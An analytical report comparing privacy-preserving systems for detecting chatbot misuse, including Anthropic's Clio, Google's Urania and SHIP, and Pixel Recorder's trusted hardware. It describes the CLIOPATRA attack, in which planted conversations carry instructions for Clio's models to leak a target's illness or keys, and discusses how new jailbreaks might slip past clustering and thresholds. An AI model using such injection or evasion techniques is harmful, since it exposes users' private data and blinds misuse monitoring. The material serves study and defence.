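Rivera Cardoso and Rogers extended the tree to items that nobody has listed in advance. Their general method makes a thresholded table for each block and adds the tables together. A pattern with ten conversations a day would not appear in the tables for short blocks, but a block of 64 days contains 640 of them, enough to pass the threshold. This method requires the program to keep the full stream of events, which is awkward for a company that deletes old chats, so they also designed a version that needs only the current totals.

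Their guarantee covers a single event, such as one conversation, over the whole life of the system, and they don't limit how many events one person contributes. The guarantee for the year of daily tables covers everything a user contributed that year, but it requires a higher threshold or a higher epsilon.

For a list of known templates, the program can also save epsilon by picking a new ranking only when a private check finds that some item has clearly overtaken those at the top. Joseph and colleagues note that the technique behind this check provably has no counterpart in the local model, which is why they needed voting. The number of updates must be fixed in advance. When Rivera Cardoso and Rogers allowed only one update in a simulation, the program used it before finding the most common item, and its error kept growing afterwards.

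### Follow-up questions

An analyst who sees a suspicious template in the table will want to know whether its users are mostly on free accounts, or whether they also asked about something else. Each answer is another statistic about the same people, so it uses some of the same privacy budget as the table. The advanced composition bound on total privacy loss holds even if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers.

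Ten follow-up questions a week at epsilon 0.1 would add 520 analyses to the year's 365 tables, raising the total epsilon under advanced composition from 15.4 to 27.4. Twenty follow-ups at 0.1 in one day would add up to an epsilon of 2 for a user included in all of those counts, 20 times the epsilon of the table that prompted the questions.

Further analysis of the published tables uses no additional privacy budget. A breakdown by country uses no more of the budget than a single count if the program computes it in one step, since each user is in only one country. But if the program publishes only the countries that have users, each country's count has to exceed the threshold separately, so a template with 300 users spread over ten countries may be missing from the breakdown.

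A developer is therefore better off reserving part of the privacy budget for investigations before the year begins. Otherwise, in a crisis, it must choose between leaving a question unanswered and weakening a guarantee it has already given users. Staff can read the raw conversations without using any of the budget, but the guarantee doesn't cover what they learn.

### A budget that renews every day

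A daily budget does limit what the published tables reveal about a person's activity on any one day. Suppose someone tries a jailbreak once, on a Tuesday, in a system that publishes one table a day at epsilon 0.1. Only Tuesday's table uses that conversation, so apart from the small delta, the conversation changes the probability of any set of published results by at most about 11%, no matter how many tables follow.

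A person who uses the jailbreak every day for a month contributes to 30 tables, and adding the daily epsilons raises the limit to an epsilon of 3, or a factor of 20. The daily guarantee also assumes that unused epsilon expires each day. Apple's software carried it forward, so even the guarantee for a single day depended on how much a person had typed in the weeks before.

Renewing the privacy budget cannot undo earlier privacy losses. Deleting old reports helps protect against a future thief or a curious employee, but anyone who has already copied them or saved the published tables can still combine that data with new reports. Reports from different people who behave alike can also be combined.

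The alternative is a lifetime cap on total epsilon, after which a device stops reporting or sends only noise. This gives users a guarantee that does not weaken over time, but a misuse monitor would gradually stop getting useful data from the service's most regular users. At an epsilon of 1 a day and a lifetime cap of 30, a device that reports every day reaches the cap after a month. The cap would also be hard to enforce for people who abuse a service through many accounts, because each new account gets a new budget.

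## Anthropic's Clio: a minimum group size without formal privacy

Google, Apple and Microsoft counted short items such as homepages, words and minutes of app use. Conversations are longer and rarely repeat word for word, so Anthropic's Clio groups them by meaning. It shows analysts a group only if it includes enough people, but it adds no noise to the count. Tamkin and colleagues described Clio in December 2024, and Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights.

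### From conversations to clusters

Clio starts with a sample of conversations. For each one, a small model (Claude 3 Haiku in the 2024 version) answers a question such as what the user asked for. Tamkin and colleagues call this step facet extraction. The answer can be at most two sentences long, and the model is instructed to leave out names, places and other proper nouns.

Clio then converts each answer into an embedding of 768 numbers. An algorithm called k-means places k centres among these embeddings and assigns each conversation to the nearest one, forming k clusters, of which there can be thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact value of k secret because abusers could use it to work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice.

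Next, Clio drops every cluster that has too few conversations or too few accounts. A larger model reads 50 answers from each remaining cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and a two-sentence description, again with instructions to omit private details. Finally, a model rates each description for privacy on a scale of 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that score below 3. A score of 3 means that the text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

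Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a Clio run on 100,000 conversations cost $49. At that price, analyzing one conversation from each of the ten million users in the running example would cost about $4,900 a day.

Running Clio on a sample costs less but makes new misuse harder to detect. A daily sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 50 uses of the new jailbreak template on day 1, 100 on day 2 and 400 on day 4. With k set to 1,000, clusters would average 250 conversations, so k-means might group the template with older role-play prompts for the first few days.

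### How well the sorting works

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations in 15 languages, divided among 20 known topics. Clio matched 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and its accuracy was above 92% in every language. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of harmful requests. The researchers attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also made the synthetic conversations worse, and partly to overlap between the topics. When staff checked 5,904 assignments of real conversations by hand, about 3% did not clearly belong in their cluster.

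Sorting conversations by topic is easier than measuring whether a topic is growing. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters. A developer who compares Monday's clusters with Tuesday's could mistake a difference between runs for a new trend. Anthropic recommends fixed categories instead for measuring how common something is.

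The labels can also make conversations sound worse than they are. Clio's prompts favour cluster names that clearly describe harm, and Anthropic gives the example of legal guidance labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Safety staff can open the conversations and correct such a mistake, but a researcher who sees only the label cannot.

### What Clio found

In late September 2024, Clio identified the search-engine keyword scheme described earlier, according to Tamkin and colleagues. It also found many accounts using an identical, complex prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play, and several accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Staff investigated and removed all of these accounts. Anthropic doesn't usually ban anyone for a single violation of its rules on explicit content, but staff removed the role-play accounts because they were coordinated.

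In the months before the US elections of November 2024, a model picked out conversations about politics or voting, and Clio clustered only those. Most of the activity that Anthropic then removed was ordinary campaign work that its rules prohibit, such as writing campaign material. Staff also ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude operated a computer, an ability it gained in October 2024. They used the results to adjust safeguards and act against some accounts, but Tamkin and colleagues give no example of an unexpected harm found this way.

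Clio also helped find mistakes in the classifiers that check conversations one at a time. Claude rated 500,000 conversations for how concerning they were, and Tamkin and colleagues compared each cluster's average rating with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. Where the two disagreed, the classifiers had often flagged requests for résumé help, programmers' security questions, and discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. This comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct, so it would not reveal a harm that both Claude and the classifiers overlook.

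When Anthropic runs Clio for safety purposes, it turns off the minimum group size and the privacy audit of the descriptions. A small number of authorized staff can then trace a cluster to the individual accounts in it, which a differentially private output would not allow.

The misuse findings therefore show that grouping by meaning works, but they come from runs without Clio's main privacy protections. A minimum group size would probably not have hidden the search-engine and role-play clusters, because they were large, but it might have hidden smaller schemes.

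### Why Clio has no epsilon

Tamkin and colleagues decided against differential privacy because it is difficult to apply to a system that "produces rich textual descriptions". One person can change a count by at most 1, but a single unusual conversation might change one word of a cluster's description or all of it, and nobody can calculate a limit on that change in advance.

They say the same of k-anonymity, an older standard that requires every published group to contain at least k people. Liu and colleagues describe Clio's protection as loosely based on k-anonymity. They point out that it also depends on how well the models follow instructions to omit private details, which could change with each new model.

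Tamkin and colleagues measured Clio's privacy rather than proving a guarantee. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw text contained private information. After the first model summarized each conversation, the figure fell to 1.5%. Almost all the final cluster descriptions scored 5 for privacy, and the rest scored 4. The model that gives these scores correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test descriptions, about half of which had fictional private details added. None of these tests included an attacker trying to make Clio reveal private information.

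### Planting all but one member of a group

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz did try this in *CLIOPATRA*, a paper for the NeurIPS 2026 conference. Kairouz is also one of the Google researchers who developed Urania, a differentially private alternative to Clio.

Suppose Clio publishes only clusters of at least 50 conversations. An attacker knows a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the target's disease. The attacker submits 49 conversations that resemble what the target probably asked. If the target's conversation lands in the same cluster, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio publishes a description of it. If not, Clio drops the cluster. The attacker wrote the other 49 conversations, so any disease in the description must come from the target. The planted conversations also contain instructions for Clio's models to repeat the target's details instead of removing them.

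Annamalai and colleagues attacked their own copy of Clio. They left out the final privacy audit and tested it separately. For each of 100 targets, they mixed one synthetic medical conversation with 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of real chats. For comparison, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to guess each target's disease from age, gender and symptom alone, and it was right 22% of the time.

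The attack worked best against a copy of Clio built from Qwen models, where it named a disease for 65% of the targets and was right 98.4% of the time. Against a copy built from Claude models, for which Clio's prompts were written, it named a disease for only 17% of the targets, but every one was correct. For the other targets, the attacker could tell that the attack had failed and make no guess.

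Hiding the target among more conversations made exposure less likely. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack on the Claude version named a disease for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Even among 100,000, every disease it named was correct, so the larger dataset did not protect the few people who were still exposed.

Across four families of models, 163 cluster descriptions revealed a target's disease. The privacy auditing model flagged none of them and gave more than half the top privacy score. It had looked for names and places, and it treated age, gender and illness as generic facts. Its 98% accuracy in Anthropic's own test is little evidence that it can catch this kind of leak.

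Another test targeted coding conversations that each contained a random 24-character key. The attack extracted the key from 56 of 100 conversations. The target conversations asked that the key appear unchanged, which probably made the attack easier.

All of these experiments included the target's conversation in the data. With real traffic, the attacker would also need Clio to sample that conversation.

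### Fixed and noisy minimums

The attack works because the attacker controls the count. With 49 planted conversations, the probability that Clio publishes the cluster is 0 without the target and 1 with the target. The definition of differential privacy would then require

1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ,

which is impossible for any epsilon unless delta is 1, and a delta of 1 promises nothing. Raising the minimum to 500 would not change this calculation. The attacker would just have to plant 499 conversations.

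Suppose Clio added Laplace noise with scale 1 to the size of each cluster and published those whose noisy size was at least 50. The cluster would appear with probability ½e⁻¹, or 18.4%, without the target and 50% with the target. The second probability is e times the first, which is the largest ratio an epsilon of 1 allows. An attacker who was 50% sure that the target was in the cluster would become 73.1% sure after seeing the cluster published, instead of certain.

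The proof is the same as for the table of search queries, and it holds even if the attacker wrote every other conversation in the data. But it assumes that adding one conversation leaves the other clusters unchanged, which ordinary k-means can't guarantee.

This noise would affect Clio's results very little. A cluster of 60 would almost always appear, and a minimum of 50 is well above the 19 users needed for a delta of 10⁻⁸.

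Google draws the same distinction in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025), which describes plans to add a fixed minimum to an analytics system. The paper says the minimum suits only customers who trust whoever runs the system, because fabricated inputs can make a group look larger than it is. *STAR* (2021), which presents a protocol for revealing only values that enough people report, notes that all such threshold systems are open to an attacker who poses as many users. Noise limits what the attacker can learn about one real person grouped with fake accounts, but those accounts can still push an invented cluster into the results.

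Exact percentages can also reveal groups smaller than a fixed minimum. In an example from Anthropic, a cluster of 100 conversations is 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium". Clio hides the remaining category because it is too small, but anyone can work out that one conversation was "high". Anthropic does not treat this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something sensitive about an identifiable person or group.

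A noisy minimum alone would not have stopped the attack on Clio, however, because the cluster's description reveals the disease. An attacker could plant 70 conversations so that the cluster always appears, then read its description. The description needs its own protection, which Urania provides by writing descriptions only from noisy counts of keywords.

### The 2026 pilot and its audit

Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic. The company acknowledged the overall risk, commented on how feasible the attack was, and said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter limits on access to Clio. Annamalai and colleagues doubt these measures will be enough, because filters miss things and an attacker can disguise the leaked text. In one version of the attack, the planted instructions made the published description look like a request for help with a research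 paper.

Damien Desfontaines pointed out in *Research highlight* (2026) that researchers have known for decades that k-anonymity fails against people who plant data, and that Clio's original privacy analysis had missed this possibility. But Desfontaines, who works on differential privacy professionally, added that Clio might not need it in practice, because Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly and sampling probably gave users some protection.

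Anthropic began sharing more in August 2026. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford and Oxford and the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR designed their own studies. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers never saw the conversations, and Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before giving it to them. The company then published the results and said it hoped to expand the program.

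Some clusters in these studies described misuse, and Anthropic passed them to its safeguards team. So Clio can point to misuse even with its minimum group size. The published results are less useful for tracking jailbreaks because Anthropic withheld descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. Anthropic altered or removed less than 5% of the clusters in each study.

Anthropic also commissioned an audit from a lab at Imperial College London. The auditors had two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits and the clusters that Anthropic was about to publish. They could not identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

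Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit does not rule out their attack, because outside researchers, or people they know, now have both a reason to plant conversations and inside knowledge of the study. They say Anthropic's report did not consider this combination. This is only partly fair, since Anthropic discusses planted conversations and malicious researchers in its appendix, though as separate threats, and judges neither to be serious. Anthropic argues that an outsider would not know the question or the dates in advance, and that researchers cannot run the tool themselves. A researcher who told a friend what to plant would get around at least some of these obstacles.

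The objection to the audit itself is stronger. The auditors received finished clusters, so they could not plant conversations in the data. Their failure to identify anyone is good evidence about people who only read the published data, but almost no evidence about an attacker who had planted conversations beforehand.

Sampling is probably the best protection users have. Anthropic does not publish its total traffic, but if a study sampled one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would have to plant about 49,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that malicious actors reportedly send Claude huge numbers of conversations already. Even if they do, an attacker can't force the target's conversation into the sample, and it would have only a one in 1,000 chance of being selected.

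A misuse monitor that ran every day would give the attacker many more chances. Someone who discussed an illness with Claude daily for a year would have about a 31% chance of appearing in at least one daily sample. Planting 49,000 conversations a day for that year would take about 18 million. Anthropic argues that combining its studies would not help an attacker much, since each uses a new sample and a different period, but says it would reconsider if it began following usage over time.

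## Google's Urania: differential privacy for chatbot conversations

Anthropic's researchers left differential privacy out of Clio because nobody can calculate how much one conversation might change a written description. Google Research's Urania avoids that calculation by using differential privacy to select a short list of keywords for each group of conversations. A language model then writes the description from the keywords alone.

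### From conversations to keywords

Urania, as Liu and colleagues describe it, starts much like Clio. A language model summarizes each conversation in at most 20 words, and a second model turns the summary into an embedding of 768 numbers. The first model's prompt includes an instruction to ignore conversations that are not in English, so a developer would have to change it to find misuse in other languages.

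Urania then groups the embeddings with a private version of k-means. Ordinary k-means returns the cluster centres and a list showing which cluster each conversation belongs to. The private version returns only the centres, with noise added, because the list would expose individual conversations. Urania assigns each conversation to its nearest centre but never publishes the assignments.

This noise distorts the centres of small clusters most. A centre is the average of a cluster's embeddings, and a simple way to make it private is to add normally distributed noise to their sum. At an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 10⁻⁸, the noise in each of the 768 numbers needs a standard deviation of about 6.1. Each embedding has a length of 1, so the noise hardly matters in a cluster of 2,000 conversations, where it moves the centre by about 0.08. In a cluster of 150, it moves the centre by about 1.1, more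 than the length of an embedding. Urania uses a more efficient algorithm from Google's privacy library, but Liu and colleagues still found badly placed centres, some of which had no conversations assigned to them.

Next, Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops clusters whose noisy size is below a cut-off. The cluster centres are already private, so the privacy guarantee holds whatever the cut-off is, unlike in the search-log table, where the threshold had to hide queries that only one person made. Urania's cut-off mainly removes clusters that contain little but noise.

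For each remaining cluster, Urania samples conversations, and a language model chooses up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds Laplace noise to every count, and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts. One conversation can change up to five counts, so the noise scale is 5/ε. A language model then turns these keywords into a topic name and a two-sentence description.

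### Why the epsilons add

Liu and colleagues prove that Urania is differentially private with a total epsilon of

ε = ε_clustering + ε_sizes + ε_keywords

and the delta of the clustering step. Each of the three steps is private on its own, so plain composition adds their epsilons. Counting keywords in thousands of clusters costs no more than counting them in one, because each conversation belongs to only one cluster. Writing the descriptions costs nothing, because it only processes keywords that are already private.

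The proof holds however the language models behave. The models that write summaries and pick keywords process one conversation at a time, so a strange or malicious conversation can corrupt only its own embedding and five keywords, and the noise hides changes of that size. The model that writes the descriptions never receives a conversation, so planted instructions like those in the attack on Clio can't reach it.

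Knop and Liu (2025) overstate the protection when they say, in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, that this makes it impossible for the model to reveal sensitive data. A sensitive keyword can still appear if many conversations share it. At a total epsilon of 14, one of the settings evaluated, a single conversation could change the odds of an outcome by a factor of up to 1.2 million.

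The proof also doesn't account for the sampling. If Urania always draws the same number of conversations from a large cluster, a new conversation can push another out of the sample. Five counts may then rise while five others fall, which is twice the change the noise is meant to hide. In the worst case, the keyword step's epsilon is almost double the stated figure. Including each conversation independently with a fixed probability would solve this, because no conversation would displace another.

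The guarantee protects one conversation rather than everything a user wrote.

### The list of permitted words

Urania's ability to describe new topics depends on its keyword list. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. A pipeline without privacy protection put this conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", probably because "Russian" was not on its list. A new jailbreak could end up under a similarly unhelpful heading.

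Liu and colleagues tried four ways of building the list:

| List | Where the words come from | Can private chats add a word? | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term frequency | Words common in one conversation but rare in others | Yes | 46% |
| Language model | Three to five labels that a model writes for each conversation | Yes | 59% |
| Public data | WildChat conversations | No | 51% |
| Hybrid | The public list, plus words a model suggests from private chats | Yes | 45% |

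The last column gives the share of topics from the non-private pipeline that Urania also covered, with an epsilon of 8 for clustering and 4 for keyword counts. The hybrid list did no better than the public one, although it is meant to catch topics that the public data lacks. This was a weak test of whether it can do that, because the "private" conversations came from another public collection of chatbot conversations.

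Words from private conversations must pass partition selection before they can join the list. Urania adds noise to the number of conversations with each word and admits the word if the result exceeds

τ = (1/ε′) × ln[(e^ε′ + 2δ′ − 1) / ((e^ε′ + 1) δ′)],

rounded up. If each conversation supplies five words, ε′ and δ′ are a fifth of the epsilon and delta for this step. At an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 10⁻⁸, τ is 89, so a word needs about 90 conversations.

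In the running example of the jailbreak that doubles daily, a keyword specific to the template would pass the threshold four days before day 1, when the jailbreak has 125 users. This assumes that each user has one conversation per day and that the model always chooses the same keyword.

The choice of method affects whether such a keyword exists. The language model writes its labels from a short summary of the conversation, so if the summary says that the user asked for a role-play, the label will probably be "role-play". Term frequency works on the conversation's own words, so it could pick out the unusual name of a character that the jailbreak tells the chatbot to play.

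But a new word can pass partition selection and still be left off Urania's final list. The language-model method first admits several thousand words, then has a model cut them to about 200. The model is prompted to favour common, diverse and representative words if it has to choose. If 5,000 words shared 50 million mentions, they would average 10,000 each, so a word with 2,000 would be an obvious candidate for removal.

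For misuse detection, the developer should keep the longer list. It is already private, so staff can compare it with the previous day's list and investigate new words without further privacy loss. With a public list, staff could instead add the names of jailbreaks they find on forums, which uses none of the privacy budget.

### What strong privacy removed

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. Clio's code isn't public, so they compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio that they wrote. The epsilon totals in this table include 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for building the keyword list by term frequency.

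| Epsilon for clustering | Epsilon for keyword counts | Total epsilon | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | Unlimited | 91% |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

Writing descriptions from keywords instead of conversations therefore worsens the results only slightly, and most of the loss comes from the noise. Even the strictest setting has a total epsilon of 5, which lets one conversation change the odds of an outcome by a factor of almost 150.

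Liu and colleagues mainly blame the clustering. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. Between the two weakest settings, the number of summaries fell by only 11%, but topic coverage fell by 36%. They suspect that the clustering systematically leaves out some kinds of conversation, but their evaluation can't show which ones. New misuse starts out as a small, unusual group of conversations, and such groups seem the most likely to disappear because noise moves their centres the most.

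Other measures didn't show this loss. Liu and colleagues also compared each private summary with the most similar non-private one, and the average similarity was highest at the strongest privacy setting. This measure doesn't penalize missing topics, because a few hundred general summaries can each resemble a non-private summary even if most non-private summaries have no counterpart.

A language model that compared the two pipelines' summaries preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. Knop and Liu suggest that frequent, general keywords make the summaries more concise and focused. But when a model scored the summaries separately, both pipelines averaged below 1.4 out of 5. Urania's summaries were also often vague. For example, Urania described a question about reading the last character of a file as "Software Development, Version Control, and Educational Resources". Liu and colleagues acknowledge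 that human raters might be better at noticing when a summary loses detail, and detail is what a misuse investigator needs most.

### Two tests of the privacy

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the summaries revealed that one sensitive health conversation was in a dataset of 100. They ran each pipeline 200 times, including that conversation in half of the runs, and checked whether any summary resembled it. They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The AUC was 0.53 for Urania at an epsilon of 21 and 0.58 for the non-private pipeline.

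The test is too small to support Knop and Liu's claim of significantly stronger protection. With 100 runs of each kind, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so a difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. The attack also barely worked against the pipeline with no formal protection.

The attack in *CLIOPATRA* is a harder test, because it extracted diseases from Clio with almost perfect precision. Annamalai and colleagues also tried it on a worst-case version of Urania whose keyword list was the possible diseases. At an epsilon of 25, noise often put the wrong disease in the summary, and the attack's confident guesses were correct 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the language model. At an epsilon of 50, 58% to 100% were correct.

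Noise can make a real attack less effective even at an epsilon of 25, where the formal privacy guarantee is very weak. But the results at an epsilon of 50 show that this protection can disappear, and a developer cannot know in advance at what epsilon a better attack would succeed.

### The jailbreak inside a cluster

Suppose the developer runs Urania on one conversation a day from each of the ten million users, and the list includes a keyword that fits the jailbreak. The average cluster has thousands of conversations, enough to pass the size cut-off. The jailbreak template is more likely to be missed because it is grouped into a larger cluster on a familiar topic, such as role-play.

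With 3,700 clusters, the average cluster would have about 2,700 ordinary conversations. If the template's 2,000 conversations all joined an average cluster on day 1, they would make up 43% of it. With 300 clusters, the average cluster would have about 33,000 ordinary conversations, and the template's would make up only 6% of the total.

Suppose Urania samples 100 conversations from each cluster and keeps ten keywords. At the strongest privacy setting, the noise in each count has a scale of 5. Among 200 keywords that nobody used, the tenth-highest noisy count would be about 12. The template's keyword, with about six real mentions, would usually rank below ten of these unused keywords. The cluster's real keywords would also fill some of the ten places, so the template's keyword would plausibly need about 20 mentions to be kept.

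Conversations that use the same jailbreak template may also be split across clusters, because Urania's summaries describe what users asked for, and people put different requests into the same template. If one user wants malware and another wants an explicit story, k-means may put their conversations in different clusters. The table shows when the keyword would reach 20 mentions if the template's conversations stay in one cluster or are spread evenly over 20 clusters.

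| Number of clusters | Template in one cluster | Template spread over 20 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 3,700 | One day before day 1 | Day 4 |
| 300 | Day 4 | Day 8 |

More data should let private k-means find more clusters at the same epsilon, so 300 clusters may be too few for ten million conversations. The developer could also keep conversations that use the template in the same cluster by asking the first model how the user tried to influence the chatbot, instead of what the user wanted.

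Even in the best case, the keyword appears in a summary days after it would have passed partition selection. A developer trying to spot a new jailbreak would do better to watch the list of words that pass, and use the clusters to find out what people are doing with the jailbreak.

### Counting labels without clusters

Clusters also make it hard to measure growth. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) points out that Urania learns new clusters from each dataset, so a cluster in one analysis may have no counterpart in the next. This means a developer can't simply subtract a cluster's count on Monday from its count on Tuesday.

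Razeghi's method, DP-SPIN, counts a fixed list of concepts instead. Each conversation has a total weight of at most 1, which can be split among several concepts (three in the main experiments). In one version, the program adds Laplace noise to every concept's total and publishes the ten highest. If a third of the weight of each conversation using the jailbreak went to that concept, its total on day 1 would be about 667. That is far above the noise at an epsilon of 1, but too small for the top ten among ten million conversations. However, because noise is added to every total, the developer could look at all of them and compare them from day to day.

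Razeghi also inserted artificial records about a chosen concept to see how many it took for that concept to reach the published list. Adding more records generally made the concept more likely to appear there. But the concept was on the fixed list from the start, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method can discover a misuse that nobody has named.

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), also from Google Research, combines discovered and predefined labels. The system first uses the analysts' questions to determine which attributes to record, such as a user's intent or topic. For each attribute, a language model proposes categories from the conversations, and a noisy threshold removes the rare ones. Another model then uses its general knowledge to add categories that appear to be missing. The system repeats these steps within each category to create up to three levels of detail.

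The system divides its epsilon among all attributes and levels, so the threshold is higher than for a single list. With four attributes, three levels, a total epsilon of 1 and a delta of 10⁻⁸, a new category needs about 175 conversations at each level. A consistently labelled jailbreak would probably pass the threshold three days before day 1, when it has 250 users.

The categories from general knowledge could include a misuse that is still too rare to pass this threshold, but they are poor evidence that it is happening. At the same settings, the noise in their counts has a standard deviation of about 85 and the cut-off is only 10, so a category with no conversations in it would pass the cut-off almost half the time.

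Chen and colleagues compared their system, SHIP, with a version of Urania on WildChat, using 300 factual questions about the conversations. At an epsilon of 1, an AI agent answered 63% correctly from SHIP's output and 6% from Urania's. At an epsilon of 10, the figures were 59% and 7%. They note that SHIP was designed for this task, and that both SHIP and the reference answers used three levels of categories, which may have favoured SHIP. In one of their examples, Urania put a request to proofread a passage about calculus in a badly mixed cluster called "Technical Mathematics, Precise Translation, and Backend Development".

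SHIP failed on conversations that moved through several topics. It missed the longer sequences because each exact sequence was rare, even when its individual topics were common. It could miss a jailbreak that works through a series of ordinary-looking messages for the same reason. Chen and colleagues leave the discovery of unanticipated patterns to future work.

### Synthetic conversations

SHIP's final output is a synthetic table whose rows describe invented conversations with roughly the same combinations of categories as the real ones. Other methods generate synthetic text, which staff could read and search as often as they liked without using more epsilon. This would help when they don't yet know what to look for.

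It is much less clear whether rare misuse would survive in the synthetic text. *ACTG-ARL* (2025), which describes one such method, compares the mix of topics in synthetic text with that in private data from bioRxiv, a server for biology papers. It uses 50 topics, so the average topic covers 2% of the text. The jailbreak's share on day 1 is 0.02%, a hundred times smaller, and losing something that small would hardly affect the result.

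If the generator preserved that share, 100,000 synthetic conversations would include about 20 uses of the template. But a language model can write a jailbreak that it learned elsewhere, so finding one in the synthetic text would not prove that any user had tried it. To check, the developer would still need a noisy count of the real conversations that contain it.

### What Google used in 2026

Google has continued to work on Urania. In a June talk, *A DP Framework for Gaining Insights into AI Chatbot Use*, Pravilov (2026) covered Urania's practical uses and the operational challenges of applying it.

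The following month, Google published *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use its AI products. The study covered 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April and used privacy protections closer to Clio's. Automated filters removed identifying details, models summarized and clustered the conversations, and the system discarded clusters with fewer than ten users. Like Clio's minimum, this is a fixed cut-off without noise, so an attacker could reach it with nine fake accounts.

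The study then matched the clusters to official lists of occupations, work tasks and household activities. These lists let economists compare AI use with government statistics, but they are poorly suited to detecting new uses. Iscenko and colleagues do not settle how to better detect entirely new kinds of work that AI makes possible.

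## Google's Pixel Recorder: finding new labels inside trusted hardware

Urania limits what a published summary reveals, but whoever runs it can still read the raw conversations. Google has built a system meant to keep even its own staff from reading raw data, and uses it to study Recorder, an app that records and transcribes speech on Pixel phones. According to *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025), the app's developers wanted to know what people record, such as reminders, notes to self or business meetings.

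### From a transcript to a noisy count

If a user has turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting, the phone encrypts some of the user's transcripts and uploads them. Each upload carries an access policy, which names the programs that may process it and the epsilon and delta they must apply. Google stores the encrypted files but doesn't hold the keys. A key service keeps the keys inside a trusted execution environment and releases them only to the named programs, which must also be running in trusted execution environments.

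Inside the trusted hardware, a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, processes one transcript at a time and outputs a label that answers the analyst's question, such as what the topic is. The program resets the model after each upload, so instructions planted in one transcript can change only that transcript's label. Another program then counts the labels, adds noise to the counts, and withholds any label whose count is below a threshold, as with the table of search queries. Analysts can supply the list of labels or let the program find them in the data. In an illustration from *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, a June 2026 talk by Google's Rakshita Tandon, the system releases "Reminder" and "Business Meeting" but withholds "Alien encounter".

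The key service records which uploads each analysis has used, to keep Google from averaging away the noise over repeated runs. It keeps this record in the same memory as the keys, so erasing the record would also erase the keys needed to read the uploads.

The amount of noise depends on how many labels one upload may contribute, and the system sets that limit at about the 83rd percentile of labels per upload. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* shows why even this step needs noise. Suppose an attacker surrounds Alice's upload with 82 fake uploads that have one label each and 17 that have two. Alice's upload is then 83rd in order, so the exact percentile would be 2 if she has an embarrassing second label and 1 if she doesn't. The system therefore computes a noisy percentile from a random share of the uploads and leaves those uploads out of the final count.

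### What Google learned

The published result is a chart of how common various topics are in Recorder transcripts. It doesn't show how often Gemma chose the right topic. Recorder is evidence that a company can run such a system on real users' data. It isn't evidence that the system would catch a jailbreak, because Google wasn't looking for misuse.

Lagzdin gives a user-level epsilon of 1 for finding the labels, as do Ramage and Tandon. According to the technical paper, the system currently protects a single upload. Both can be true only if each phone uploads once per analysis. Even then, the epsilons of daily analyses would add up.

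The system is also small for use with a chatbot. Tandon reports that it runs only on ordinary processors (CPUs) and handles up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch. Limits on speed and memory make it hard to use models with more than 20 billion parameters. Google plans to add graphics chips and its own AI chips, which would also allow private clustering like Urania's.

In the running example of a jailbreak template whose users double daily, suppose the developer draws one random batch of 100,000 from the ten million users. On day 1 the batch contains about 20 of the template's 2,000 users. With a threshold of 19, the template has about a 60% chance of being detected that day and is almost certain to be detected on day 2. Counting everyone would reveal it six days before day 1, but would take about 100 times as much computing.

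These dates assume, as with Urania, that the prompt brings the template out instead of producing a broad label such as "role-play".

### What attestation proves

A phone can't directly inspect the software running in Google's data center, so it relies on a procedure called attestation. When the protected machine starts, its processor computes a fingerprint of the first software it loads. That software fingerprints the next layer, and so on up to the key service. The processor signs the result with a key certified by the processor's manufacturer. The phone uploads data only if the key service and the access policy both appear in a public, tamper-resistant log.

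*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) calls this a chain of trust. The phone checks only the key service, which checks every other program. Google publishes the source code, and anyone who compiles it should get the same fingerprint, so outsiders can find out exactly which code handled the data.

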